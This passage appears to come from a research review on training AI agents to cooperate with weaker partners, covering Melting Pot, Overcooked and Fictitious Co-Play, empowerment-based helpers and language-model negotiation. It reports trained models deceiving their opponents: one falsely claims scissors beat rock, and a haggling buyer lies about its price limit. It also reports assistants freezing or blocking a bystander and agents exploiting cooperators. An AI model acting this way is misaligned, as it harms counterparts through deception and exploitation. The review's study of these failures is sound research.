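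Varied preferences also led to unequal work. McKee and colleagues studied one successful population in each game and found that agents with higher targets cleaned more in Cleanup and more often spared the last apple of a patch in HarvestPatch. The other agents in their episodes also tended to earn more relative to them. Their reward encouraged this, so it is weak evidence of exploitation, but it suggests how such agents might fare among selfish strangers. McKee and colleagues tested them only with members of their own population.

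### Preferences that evolve

Instead of choosing preferences by hand, Wang and colleagues let them evolve. Each of their agents had a second, very small network that took in every player's recent rewards and produced an extra reward for the agent. Population-based training adjusted this network over many episodes, while ordinary learning adjusted the policy. They tried three arrangements in Cleanup and Harvest:

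| Who has a reward network | How the system chooses groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own, selected by that agent's return | At random | No better than selfish agents in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own, selected by that agent's return | Cooperators with cooperators, defectors with defectors | High returns in both |
| All five players share one, selected by the group's return | At random | High returns in both |

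In the first arrangement, a preference for cleaning spreads only if the agents that have it earn more than others. When groups are random, free riders earn more than cleaners, so evolution favours selfish preferences. Sorting agents by how much they cooperate keeps free riders away from cleaners. Sharing a reward network removes the competition between preferences within a group, because a network spreads only if the group of five players does well as a whole.

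Sorting can misclassify agents that differ in ability. In Cleanup, the system ranked agents by how many steps they spent cleaning, so it would classify an agent that cannot clean as a defector. In Harvest, it ranked an agent as more cooperative the further its return fell below the group's average, so a selfish agent that is bad at collecting apples would be ranked as cooperative. Neither problem arose in the experiment, where all agents had the same abilities.

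The shared network avoids these rankings, but it protects a weaker partner only if the group's total return depends on that partner. Every agent in the group must also use the same network, and Wang and colleagues didn't test these agents with partners from outside the group.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

The original version of Melting Pot supports such tests. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) combined 21 games with co-players they had trained in advance, producing over 80 test scenarios. The agents under test may practise in the game itself but never with these co-players, and they can't learn further during a test. They outnumber the co-players in some scenarios and are outnumbered in others.

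The main score is the average return of the agents under test and leaves out the strangers. An agent can therefore score well by exploiting cooperators, and in some scenarios this is the intended behavior. In one Cleanup scenario, three agents join four strangers that do almost nothing but clean. Leibo and colleagues describe eating the apples and leaving the cleaning to the strangers as the right choice. They also call the aggressive move the correct policy in a Chicken scenario where all seven strangers give way. Their advice for scenarios where the strangers retaliate is probably to cooperate until near the end of the episode and then defect.

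The suite also includes a test in which every player is a copy of the same agent. An agent that free rides on everyone does badly in it because nobody cleans. But an agent that cooperates with its equals and exploits only weaker partners would pass, since the test includes no weaker partners.

Leibo and colleagues propose a second set of measures that covers the strangers' average return and how equally they share it. They used these to compare selfish agents with prosocial agents trained to maximise all players' average reward. On average, strangers earned more alongside prosocial agents. In Chicken, they earned far more, but their returns were slightly less equal, probably because not all of them found a prosocial agent to exploit.

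The prosocial agents' own scores were lower overall. In Stag Hunt, two of the three kinds scored close to random play because they had trained only with other cooperators and could not cope with defectors. In Cleanup, though, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

The strangers' returns are also only relative. Leibo and colleagues rescaled them so that the agent that was worst for the strangers scores 0 and the best scores 1. The scores show which agents were better for the strangers, but a high score does not mean that the strangers did better than they would have alone.

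## Training an agent to help a less capable partner

When Madhushani and colleagues added less skilled partners to a training population, a selfish agent earned more, either by cooperating better or by taking more from its co-players. Two lines of research change the reward so that the agent can't gain by taking from its partner. One gives both agents the same reward. The other rewards the more capable agent for the options its partner has, without telling it the partner's goal.

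### A kitchen with one shared reward

Much of the shared-reward research tests agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version. Two chefs share a small grid kitchen. They put three tomatoes or onions into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Each delivery gives both chefs the same reward.

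Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained without human data did very well with each other but much worse with a human stand-in, a network trained to imitate recorded human games. One cause is that self-play settles on arbitrary conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two chefs can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose different directions. If two agents train separately and each is equally likely to learn either direction, half of such pairs will clash.

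Self-play does not correct this by itself. In a competitive game, an agent's opponent keeps looking for weaknesses, so the agent keeps meeting new situations. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that agents in a cooperative game stop meeting new situations, because once a pair has found a convention that works, neither agent gains by trying another.

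Self-play also leaves an agent unprepared for clumsy partners, because its training partner improves along with it. The agent rarely has to decide what to do when the other chef stands in a doorway or never brings a dish.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, addressed both problems with a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). It has two stages:

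1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, differing only in their random starting networks, and save each one at three points: before any training, when it earns half its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze all the saved agents and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from among them.

The different starting networks lead to different conventions, and the three saved copies differ in skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

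Strouse and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of unfamiliar partner. They also trained versions without the less skilled copies, and versions whose partners had different network designs. The table shows the average number of deliveries each pair made in a 540-step game, across five kitchens.

| Training partners | With a human stand-in | With varied self-play agents | With an untrained agent |
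|---|---|---|---|
| All three skill levels (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| All three skill levels, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the less skilled copies cut deliveries by more than half with the human stand-in and by almost 90 percent with an untrained partner. Having three times as many training partners does not explain the full method's advantage. In a separate test, FCP trained with only 12 partners (four self-play agents, each saved at three skill levels) and still made 8.4 deliveries with the human stand-in, compared with 4.7 for the agent that trained with 32 experts.

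An untrained partner does little useful work, so the FCP agent must have done most of the cooking in those games. It had trained with similar partners, so its score of 8.6 is less surprising than the 1.0 scored by the version trained without them. An agent trained only with experts can apparently fail at a task it could largely do alone.

#### Results with people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method and earned 10 cents per dish. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 3.4 dishes per game across all the agents. Teams with an FCP agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with agents from self-play, from a population that trained together, from training with an imitation of human play, or from the version of FCP that trained only with experts.

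People preferred the FCP agent to each of the others, although their preference for it over the agent trained on human data was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). One person's comment suggests why training partners mattered. They noticed that some agents walked around them, while others got stuck until they moved out of the way. People stood still much of the time, and an agent trained only with competent agents would rarely have encountered a partner who did.

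These people may have lacked the agent's speed and practice, but they had their own ideas about how to play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where FCP's training partners all make only onion soup because it is the efficient choice. When a person tries to make tomato soup, the FCP agent spoils it. Saving partners at several stages of training varies their skill but not their preferences.

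### More kitchens and more kinds of partner

FCP also trains an agent for one task at a time, and Jha and colleagues showed that little of its skill carries over when the task changes. In their game, two agents must move to different green squares. An FCP agent can learn to go up if its partner goes down, but this rule fails when the squares move. Jha and colleagues instead trained agents with ordinary self-play and changed the positions of the agents and squares in every episode. On the original layout, which they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, close to the best possible 0.955.

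The same approach worked in Overcooked, where Jha and colleagues generated kitchens automatically. In games with people, their agent scored higher than agents trained with varied partners in a fixed kitchen. A convention tied to one spot is useless if the pots move every episode, so varying the task can partly replace training with varied partners.

Training in many layouts does not fully replace training with varied partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a game where both agents must stand on the same goal. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When the goal positions and partners were both new, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with the paper's method, which uses many layouts and partners saved early, midway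 and late in training.

Their agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to predict to some extent what its partner will do. Removing the next-state prediction clearly lowered its scores with unfamiliar agents. In Overcooked, 73 people played with this agent and five others, including FCP. It earned the highest average reward, although it had never trained in either of the two kitchens and four of the other agents had trained specifically in them. People also rated it the most adaptable.

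The agent seems to estimate how skilled its partner is. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal activity whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and their accuracy rose during the game. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, since that partner was likely to add another. With a less trained partner, it tended to put the onion in a different pot, where that onion completed a soup. This is a single example, and the estimates only loosely matched how experienced human partners said they were.

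*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise reports that training with varied suboptimal partners helped an agent coordinate with people, in a test with 40 people. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to create varied partners. The model describes different styles of play, such as a chef who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and then writes a program for each. In Overcooked, the lowest score with any unfamiliar partner was 31.2 for an agent trained with these programs and 0 for FCP.

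That comparison has two weaknesses. First, the standard deviation over five runs was 44.6, so the high average probably came from only some of the runs. Second, the FCP agent almost never put an onion in a pot, whereas the 2021 agent must have filled pots itself to make 8.6 deliveries with untrained partners. Teiletche and colleagues used a different learning method, and their version of FCP may have learned less well.

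### Rewarding a partner's options

All these methods require the developer to specify the shared goal. An agent that does not know its partner's goal could still help by opening doors, clearing paths or fetching things useful for many goals. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) turned this idea into a reward in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They call the partner the leader because it pursues its own goal while the other agent learns to help.

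Their simplest measure counts the states that the leader could reach within n steps. A second measure also considers how likely each state is, using the entropy

H = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s),

where P(s) is the probability that the leader is in state s after n steps. Entropy is high when many states are about equally likely.

Empowerment, an older measure from Klyubin and colleagues, asks how much the leader's actions determine where it ends up. It is the largest possible value of

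I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where A is the leader's sequence of actions, S is the resulting state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Several recent methods skip the maximisation and use the leader's actual policy, which gives what they call effective empowerment.

In this illustrative example, a corridor has six cells in a row, with a door between the third and fourth. The leader stands in the third cell and can step left, step right or stay. The table covers one step ahead.

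| Situation | Reachable cells | Entropy if the leader moves at random | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed | 2 | 0.92 bits | 1 bit |
| Door open | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Door open, but a moving floor carries the leader left, right or nowhere at random | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

A helper that can operate the door raises all three measures by opening it. The measures differ in the last row, where the leader may end up in any of three cells but its actions don't affect which one, so its empowerment is zero. In an environment without such randomness, entropy and effective empowerment are equal.

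#### What the helpers learned

Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained a leader to collect an apple, then froze its policy and trained a helper. In one gridworld, only the helper could open the door between the leader and the apple, by standing on a switch. With a long enough horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper learned to stay on the switch, even though it received no reward for the apple.

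In a harder test, the agents could collect an apple only if both stood beside it. The leader earned 94 percent of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 4 percent with one that moved at random. With a helper trained only to increase the leader's options, the leader scored close to what it earned with a helper that shared its reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained the same way protected a leader from pursuers better than helpers that were penalised when the leader was caught. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the leader's options provide a signal at every step, while captures are rare.

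The measure also worked in a task without a map, where a helper handed out three types of resource to two consumers that each wanted only two of the types. When the helper distributed resources at random, the consumers failed to get what they wanted 34 percent of the time. The failure rate fell to about 8 percent both when the helper was rewarded for the consumers' options and when it was rewarded for satisfying their actual preferences.

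In the apple and tag games, however, the helper's reward was the entropy of the leader's next action, calculated directly from the leader's policy. This entropy is high when the leader has several good moves. A helper in a real setting would have to estimate it by watching the leader. The leaders also had fixed policies, so the games don't show how the method would work with a partner that is still learning.

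#### An assistant that stops at decisions

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used empowerment to help people control a simulated vehicle without inferring their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code.

Predictable code gives a programmer little empowerment, because the next few words hardly affect how the program develops. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. Ellis and colleagues created training examples by cutting existing programs at a random point and keeping the longest continuation to which a language model gave a probability above a threshold. In their simulations the threshold was about 80 percent.

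With simulated programmers, this training raised the rate of correct solutions by an average of 192 percent over a baseline. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred the trained assistant to an untrained model limited to short suggestions. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions (208 per person instead of 333), and people accepted a slightly larger share of them (8.1 percent instead of 6.2). They also deleted less of what they had accepted.

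These results are better evidence for stopping early than for empowerment as a general goal. The method estimates how predictable text is, which gives only a rough upper limit on empowerment, and the study with people used a much looser threshold of about 6 percent. The main simulations also don't show a stronger agent helping a weaker one, because the assistants had 8 to 14 billion parameters and the model playing the programmer had 27 billion.

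### When more options do not help

A partner's goal may be in a place where it has few options. In the corridor example, a leader in the sixth cell can only stay or step back, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, compared with 1.58 bits in the fifth cell. A helper that looks one step ahead earns more reward if the leader stays out of the sixth cell, even if the leader wants to go there.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found this failure when they placed the apple at the end of a dead end that the leader could reach without help. With a short horizon and a high weight on the future, the helper blocked the entrance. With a longer horizon it stayed out of the way, presumably because blocking the entrance then reduced the number of reachable cells it counted. Du and colleagues' empowerment method was also sensitive to the horizon. In the same tests, it both opened the door and left the dead end clear only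 with a horizon of exactly two steps.

A helper rewarded for increasing its partner's options treats all the states the partner can reach as equally valuable, even if the partner strongly prefers some of them. Tuning the horizon does not fix this. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot outperform one that knows the person's goal. Their method is mainly useful when goals are hard to infer, or when a wrong guess would do more harm than not guessing.

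*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes measuring people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals instead of how much their actions affect the state. The measure accounts for what people know about the AI agent's behaviour, which matters when the agent's partner has less information. For example, if the agent opens a door but the partner doesn't know it is open, this adds nothing to what the partner can achieve.

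### Helping one party at another's expense

In the experiments so far, the helper's assistance could benefit or harm only its partners, except in tag, where it could also affect the pursuers. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. A user and a bystander each walk to changing goals on a 5-by-5 grid, and boxes can block their way. Only the assistant can move boxes, and its reward depends only on the user.

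Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered when its effective empowerment was lower than it would be if the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 generated layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
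| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96 percent figure is strong evidence of harm, but the others are harder to interpret. The definition implies that any drop counts, in which case an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would also show a drop in roughly half the layouts. The results also depend on the baseline, which is a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did nothing for the user. A random assistant sometimes happens to move the box and free the bystander, so this failure to help counts as disempowerment.

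In other cases, the assistant actively interfered with the bystander. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

When the assistants could freeze the bystander, the goal-directed assistant disempowered it almost every time, while the rate for the empowerment-based assistant barely changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves randomly, so freezing it brings less benefit. If so, the bystander's protection is a side effect of how the assistant estimates empowerment and might disappear with a more accurate model of the bystander.

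Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly.

A simple sum also ignores how the total is divided. Three bits for the user and none for the bystander count the same as 1.5 bits each. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) therefore treats the method of combining people's power as a design choice. It first measures how well each person could attain each possible goal, then combines these values into one figure per person, and finally combines those figures across people and over time.

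### Skill at helping and a reason to help

An agent may work well with a weaker partner because it understands what the partner can do, but it could use the same understanding to exploit that partner. Researchers cannot use Overcooked to distinguish an agent's skill at cooperating from its motive for doing so, because both players always receive the same reward and neither can gain by exploiting the other. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee an agent will act in line with its partner's preferences or welfare.

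Chess shows more clearly how skill and motive can be separate. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired a strong engine with a weak one on each side. A coin toss before every move decided which of the two played, and they could not consult each other. The weak engine, Maia, imitates players at about the 20th percentile on an online chess site. The strong engine was usually Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero.

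One of the new engines looked two moves ahead and considered which player might have to make each one. Its team scored 66.5 percent against the team led by Leela, although the engine alone scored only 14 percent against Leela in ordinary chess. Playing well with a weak partner is therefore a different skill from playing well alone. Being weaker was not enough to make an engine a good partner, since Maia did not succeed when it took the strong engine's place.

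The two weak players were copies of the same engine, but the new engine's teammate lost an average of 3.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, while Leela's teammate lost 4.21. Hamade and colleagues found that the new engine both helped its weak partner and tricked the weak opponent into worse moves. Its model of the weak player was useful for both, and the rules of the game determined which copy it helped.

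Training with less skilled partners could have the same double effect in a social dilemma. FCP teaches an agent the best response to each kind of partner. When agents share a reward, the best response to a less skilled chef is to do more of the work. When they have separate rewards, the best response to a partner that cannot retaliate may be to defect, as it was for selfish agents in mixed populations.

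Rewarding an agent for its partner's options gives it a reason to help, but the experiments do not show how strong that reason is. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers had almost no other source of reward, so they gave up little or nothing by helping. Suppose the helper in the corridor could instead collect 0.2 apples per step by leaving the door switch, and its reward were the number of apples plus w times the leader's empowerment. Holding the door open adds 0.58 bits to the leader's empowerment, so the helper would stay on the switch only if w were above about 0.34. The guilty agents in Hughes and colleagues' Dictate apples game did have to give up reward to help.

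## Language models trained to win against models that were not

In the previous experiments, the helpers' rewards depended on their partner. A company that trains a language model to negotiate is more likely to reward the model for its own results. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained small models this way and set them against a much larger model without such training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with haggling over prices. In both cases, training on the game gave a small model an advantage over larger models.

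### Three games for two models

Piche and colleagues used three ten-round games. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma. It probably appears in the language models' training data, so the prompt leaves out its name and calls the two moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 to each agent. The values change every round, and both agents can see them. Each agent states how many of each item it wants, and receives

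quantity × own request / max(quantity, sum of both requests).

If both ask for all ten hats, each therefore gets five.

In Trust-and-Split, the agents divide only ten coins, but they also have private information and exchange messages. Each agent secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each sends one message, and then both request coins at the same time. They see each other's hands at the end of the round, so each learns whether the other lied about its hand.

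In the splitting games, agents cooperate by leaving each item to whoever values it more, while a greedy agent asks for everything. The table gives average payoffs per round. The payoffs for the splitting games follow from the rules, assuming that cooperators know which agent values each item more.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperator with a greedy agent | Greedy agent with a cooperator | Both greedy |
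|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 68.3 | 141.7 | 82.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 25 | 52.5 | 27.5 |

All three games have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the temptation to defect in Trust-and-Split is very small. A greedy agent earns 2.5 more than it would under mutual cooperation, and its partner earns 25 less, because the extra coins the agent takes are worth 1 each to itself and 10 each to its partner.

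### Training on one's own reward

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in self-play. Their training rule is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges a move by comparing games with each other. The two players play several full games with the same hands or item values. If G is the discounted reward that an agent collects from a given round onwards, the advantage of its move in that round is

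A = G − (average G from the same round in the other games).

Moves with a positive advantage become more likely. Both agents are naive learners, each trained only on its own reward.

Every model ended up at the payoff for mutual greed in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all started above that level and lost their initial cooperative habits. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly improved before they collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and became greedy without improving first. The trained agents in Trust-and-Split typically told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

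Two greedy copies of the same model hurt each other equally, so Piche and colleagues tested what greed does to an untrained partner. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 17 times as many parameters. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the example they examined, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether its partner might be deceiving it.

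The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, after about 150 steps. It was the only closed model in the experiments, and Piche and colleagues could afford only one run with it. Both opponents used low reasoning effort, which may have made them easier to exploit. Each run took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor, so finding a weakness in a fixed model took little compute. Whether an agent trained against one model could exploit a different one remains untested.

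### How Advantage Alignment works

Piche and colleagues then tried a training rule that accounts for the partner. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed it for small networks. Let A_t be the agent's advantage in round t and B_t its partner's. The agent reinforces its move in round t in proportion to

A_t + βg·B_t·H_t, where H_t = gA_{t−1} + g²A_{t−2} + …

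H_t measures how well the earlier rounds went for the agent, with recent rounds counting most. The number β sets the strength of the new term, g is the discount factor, and β = 0 gives ordinary GRPO. The sign of the new term depends on both the past and the partner:

| Earlier rounds | Move that helps the partner | Move that hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Went well for the agent | More likely | Less likely |
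| Went badly for the agent | Less likely | More likely |

For example, suppose that β = 1, g = 0.9, and the agent loses 1 and its partner gains 2 from a generous move. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was 2 and nothing happened before that, H is 1.8 and the move scores −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 2.24, so training reinforces it despite the agent's immediate loss. If that advantage was −2 instead, the same move scores −4.24. Over many games, such updates push an agent towards something like tit for tat.

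The term follows from assuming that the partner chooses an action with a probability that rises exponentially with the long-term reward it expects from that action. The agent cannot change what its partner did in an earlier round, but it can change how much reward that choice brings the partner. If the partner's choice in round k helped the agent (A_k is positive) and the agent's move in round t then helps the partner (B_t is positive), the choice in round k becomes more rewarding, and a partner that learns will repeat it. The new term is the sum of A_k times B_t over all earlier rounds k.

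Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update can take a form similar to Advantage Alignment's under certain conditions. But the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment needs both agents' rewards only during training, and the trained model plays without access to its partner's rewards.

They also prove that the new term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so the term cannot move two agents away from it once they have settled there. This may partly explain why typically two of the eight runs by Piche and colleagues ended in greedy play. The models in the poorly performing runs also stopped following the required format, which points to a numerical problem in the training.

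#### A store of earlier opponents

The agent played half of its training games against earlier versions of itself, drawn from a stored collection, and the other half against its current self. The stored versions made little difference in two of the games, but in Split No-Comm they raised the agents' average payoff to 111.4, from 82.7 without them, which is almost exactly the payoff when both agents are greedy. Varied opponents alone did not prevent greed. When Piche and colleagues kept the stored versions but set β to 0, the agents became greedy in every game.

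### Three objectives against three partners

In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues compared three training objectives: the agent's own reward, the sum of both rewards, and Advantage Alignment. The greedy partner is an agent trained on its own reward. The unconditional cooperator is trained on the sum, so it never learned to punish. The table shows average payoffs per round over eight runs, with the partner's payoff in brackets where it differs.

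| Objective | With a copy | With a greedy agent | With an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50.6 (17.5) |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 (50.6) | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 (30.0) | 44.9 (37.1) |

The greedy agent earned 50.6 against the cooperator, barely more than the 49.9 that each cooperator earned when two played together. The cooperator earned almost two-thirds less than it did with another cooperator. Its payoff was even below the 25 that a cooperator should get from a greedy agent, so it probably asked for too few coins in some of the rounds where it held the winning hand.

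An agent rewarded for the sum of both payoffs therefore cooperates very well with agents trained the same way, but is easy for others to exploit. Duque and colleagues had found the same with small networks in a similar splitting game. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment missed some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to greedy agents.

The last column shows how agents trained with each objective treat a partner that cannot retaliate. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment took more than their partner, though far less than greedy agents did. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 134.0 against a cooperator whose policy Piche and colleagues wrote by hand, and the cooperator averaged 102.7. Each would have earned 127.5 if both had cooperated fully, so the agents gained 6.5 and their partner lost about 25. This is exploitation if mutual cooperation is the fair baseline. The agents earned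 109.8 when paired with a copy of themselves, and 82.0 when paired with a greedy agent, which earned 86.5.

These averages include the failed runs. If the two failed agents in each game treated the cooperator as badly as a fully greedy agent would, the other six agents in Split No-Comm would have averaged about 131 against the cooperator's 114, which would mean that even successful training left some exploitation. In Trust-and-Split, under the same assumption, the other six and the cooperator would each have averaged about 43, so the failed runs could account for the whole gap. This is a rough estimate because Piche and colleagues do not report the results of the pairings for each run.

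In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with a partner that always cooperates, although defecting would have earned them 5 per round instead of 3. They had trained only with current and earlier versions of themselves, many of which punished defection, so they may never have learned that some partners don't. Selfish agents that met exploitable policies during training, like those of Weis and colleagues, did learn to defect against them. Further training with exploitable partners might therefore remove the cooperation seen here.

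Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents to earn as much as possible from them in Trust-and-Split, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. The new agents learned to cooperate. In one example, a frozen agent answered a greedy request by taking more in a later round, then resumed cooperating once its partner did. But the new agents were naive learners, and an opponent that plans over a whole course of learning, like the shaper in ShapeLLM, might find a weakness they missed.

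Prompting alone did not replace this training. When Piche and colleagues told a model without it to play tit for tat, the model largely did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the splitting games.

### Teaching a buyer to haggle

The untrained opponents in Trust-and-Split lost partly because they believed a false claim about the rules. Liu and colleagues studied a more familiar contest, in which a buyer and a seller bargain over one product for up to six rounds. The buyer's budget and the seller's cost are secret. Liu and colleagues took the products and prices from 930 Amazon listings and set aside 128 of the listings for testing.

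If the two agree on a price, the buyer's reward is

(budget − price) / |budget − cost|,

limited to the range from −1 to 1. When the budget exceeds the cost, this is the buyer's share of the surplus. A negotiation without a deal scores 0, and an offer above the budget scores −1. A program can calculate all of this from the transcript, which is what "verifiable" means in the paper's title.

The buyer and the seller started as copies of the same Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Only the buyer trained, again with GRPO, over about 31,000 negotiations. The software also prevented the seller from going below its cost. Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases:

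| Training iterations | Opening offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall steeply from close to the full budget | The buyer takes more of the surplus |
| 12–20 | Reach a first low point | Sellers walk away, and the deal rate hits its minimum |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly | Deals recover |
| 30–60 | Fall again | About 90 percent of negotiations still end in a deal, after longer conversations |

They attribute the last phase to more sophisticated persuasion. The training curves show that the buyer could open with low offers without losing deals, but not whether this was due to its wording or its persistence. A test that repeats the same sequence of offers in neutral wording could separate the two effects.

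In the paper's example, the item for sale is a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, which it said was the highest it could go, and the seller agreed. The trained buyer got 79 percent of the surplus, partly by lying about its limit, and the untrained buyer got none.

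### Size and training compared

Liu and colleagues then had other models play the buyer against the same untrained seller, using the 128 products that the trained buyer had never seen.

| Buyer | Parameters | Share of surplus in completed deals | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained | 30 billion | 84% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Not given | 44% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 trillion | 37% | 91% |
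| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 671 billion | 33% | 92% |
| Qwen3, untrained | 30 billion | 24% | 73% |
| Qwen3, larger version, untrained | 235 billion | 17% | 79% |

The trained buyer took more than twice as large a share of the surplus as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek, and nearly twice as large a share as GPT-5.4. The clearest evidence that training made the difference comes from the first and fifth rows, which show the same model before and after training. Size made much less difference. The untrained Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters closed more deals than the untrained smaller one but took a smaller share of the surplus in those deals. Its average reward was 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the smaller model before training and 0.77 after. However, Liu and colleagues trained only one size of model, so a larger model might gain even more from the same training.

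The Nash bargaining solution would give each side half of the surplus. The trained buyer exploited the seller by that baseline, leaving it 16 percent. GPT-5.4 came close to an even split and seems to have bargained less hard than the trained buyer. That is a failure only if the aim is to take as much as possible.

#### A stronger seller and hostile sellers

These results compare buyers facing a fairly weak seller. In a direct contest with GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, against 0.18 when GPT-5.4 played both sides. Liu and colleagues also give 41 percent as the trained buyer's share in completed deals. The two figures should differ because a quarter of the negotiations ended without a deal and scored 0, so the buyer's share in completed deals was either 41 percent or about 54 percent. The trained buyer bargained far better than the other buyers, but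 it did not clearly exploit GPT-5.4, since either share is close to half.

Liu and colleagues also told the original seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. In completed deals, the trained buyer took 70 percent of the surplus from the begging seller, 50 percent from the insulting seller and 13 percent from the unyielding seller, more than any other buyer in each case. The paper reports different figures for GPT-5.4 in two places, but by either set, the trained buyer took at least twice as much as GPT-5.4 from the insulting and unyielding sellers.

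The begging seller is the closest of the three to a weaker partner, at least in how it presents itself. Liu and colleagues argue that untrained models showed "artificial empathy" towards it. Their figures give little support for this, because GPT-5.4's share fell only from 44 to 42 percent when the seller begged. The trained buyer's share fell more, from 84 to 70 percent, and it closed fewer deals. Begging helped the seller somewhat against the trained buyer but did not bring it close to half of the surplus.

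### When the other side trains too

In a follow-up, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles and trained a seller against three frozen copies of the trained buyer. The seller was again the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so neither side had a size advantage. It had one product to sell and too few messages to bargain fully with every buyer. Its reward was its share of the margin between its cost and the list price.

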